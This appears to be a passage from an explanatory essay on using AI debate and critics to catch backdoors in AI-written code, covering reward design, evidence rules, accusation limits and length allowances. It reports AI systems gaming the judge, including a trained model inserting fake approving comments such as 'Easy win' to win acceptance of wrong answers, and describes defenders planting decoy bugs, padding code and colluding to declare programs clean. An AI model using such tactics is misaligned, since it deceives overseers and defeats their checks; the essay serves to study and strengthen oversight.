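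Planted flaws make this credit safer. If developers put such a backdoor in one program in ten and withhold the credit whenever the critic misses it, a critic that searches thoroughly gains about 0.08 per program from the planted backdoors alone. Developers should also subtract the credit from the defender's reward. Otherwise, the two debaters could increase their combined reward by agreeing that every program was clean.

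Experiments have given the idea little support so far. Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in preliminary runs, but the results were no better than without a critic. Merely telling the critic to confirm correct solutions didn't work either, because the reward for attacking them outweighed the instruction.

They also tested rewards based on the true answers. They trained one critic to say whether a solution was correct, and it learned to do this reasonably well. They rewarded another for convincing the judge of the right verdict, whether by attacking the solution or supporting it, and it improved only slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge's votes were too erratic to learn from, or that the judge changed its verdict too rarely. An honest critic may therefore be able to recognize a correct program and still have trouble persuading the judge.

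### Requiring a witness

The judge could refuse to consider any accusation without checkable evidence. This would stop many sincere mistakes as well as lies. For example, a single test showed that more than 80 agents had made the same mistake about OpenSSL. Jin and Chen propose a similar filter for code reviewers, which runs the original program and the reviewer's repaired version on the same tests. If the original passes them all, the reviewer probably had nothing to repair.

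A faulty test can produce a false accusation. One of Agarwal's demonstrations appeared to show a leak in wolfSSL, another encryption library, but it had detected one of its own calculations. Running the test with and without the suspect lines, as in the file server example, helps catch this kind of error.

The rule is weak against real harms that have no convenient test, such as the XZ backdoor, the constants in Dual_EC_DRBG and step 137 of the adhesive plan. If the judge accepted only successful attacks as evidence, a saboteur could choose harms like these.

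The rule therefore has to accept different evidence for different harms. For the adhesive plan, the evidence could be an entry in a safety reference. For a biased purchasing agent, it could be a count of the agent's choices. If a critic describes something serious but can't produce such evidence, the judge could pass the claim to an expert instead of rejecting it. The company would have to limit these referrals, because a dishonest critic could otherwise flood the expert with claims.

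### One accusation, briefly stated

With the 5% error rate from earlier, a clean program has a 40% chance of being condemned if the critic can make ten accusations. Allowing only one accusation per debate reduces that chance to 5%, because the critic has to commit to a location and can't move on to another when the accusation fails.

But the critic may not know which of its suspicions is right. In the earlier example of a critic with about ten false suspects, one random pick named the harmful section only about 9% of the time. Three accusations would raise that rate to about 27%, but they would also raise the chance that the judge condemns a clean program from 5% to 14%.

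The limit could also leave a second backdoor in place. A dishonest defender might plant an obvious bug to use up the critic's only accusation. The company should therefore hold a new debate after every repair until an accusation fails or the critic has nothing more to report. The rule must also let a single accusation cover several places, so that the critic can show how step 137 of the adhesive plan depends on steps 41 and 112.

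Length limits have a similar drawback. A critic could easily describe the file server's backdoor in 150 words, but it would struggle to explain how 20 scattered excerpts work together, so it might report a simpler flaw instead.

The company could limit what the judge has to read first without limiting what the critic may submit. In the reports Stenberg considers good, a person briefly explains the problem in the first paragraph and puts the full report after it. A critic could likewise state its accusation in 150 words and attach its tests and a longer explanation. The judge would open the attachment only if the defender disputed something in it. This would reduce the advantage of length and still leave room for a subtle argument. However, Kenton and colleagues tested only limits on everything the judge could see.

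### Flooding by the defender

The defender can waste attention too, because it controls the length of the output. If it pads the 40,000-line program to 400,000 lines, the judge still has to read only the twelve accused lines, but the critic has ten times as much to search. If the critic has time to examine only 40,000 lines and doesn't know where to look, its chance of reaching the backdoor falls to about 10%. A longer program also contains more harmless code that the critic might wrongly suspect.

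A company could set a maximum length for each task, but this might encourage dense code that is harder to check. The company could also let the critic object to the length itself by presenting a shorter program that passes the same tests. The defender would then have to explain what the extra code was for. This would catch crude padding, but the shorter program might pass the tests while leaving out useful code, such as protection against rare failures.

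Padding can also influence the judge directly. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model without a critic, it began adding remarks that imitated the judge or an opponent to its solutions. In one case, it reached a wrong answer to a counting problem, then wrote imaginary comments approving its logic, including "Easy win", and the judge accepted the answer. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such imitations. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When the model faced a critic, the imitations did not appear late in training.

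The defender can overload the judge by continually supplying more context. When asked about the login code, it might reveal a settings file that supposedly disables the lines, then a second file that changes those settings, then a third that controls when the second applies. Every excerpt could be genuine and relevant. The defender should therefore have to state what each excerpt will prove before revealing it, such as "this setting removes the login from the finished product". The critic can then accept the claim or ask for a test, and in either case the judge may not need to read the file.

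The judge also needs a rule for what to decide when its time runs out. Suppose the two debaters share an allowance of 2,000 words. If the program passes once they have used it up, the defender can win just by filling the allowance, and if the program fails, the critic can win the same way. Separate allowances, like the separate clocks in chess, prevent either debater from using up the other's words.

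Even with separate allowances, a defender may run out of words before explaining why a complicated piece of code is safe. The judge would then rule against harmless code. For the file server, that mistake is usually less harmful than accepting a backdoor, because the defender can rewrite the login code so that a few lines show who gets in.
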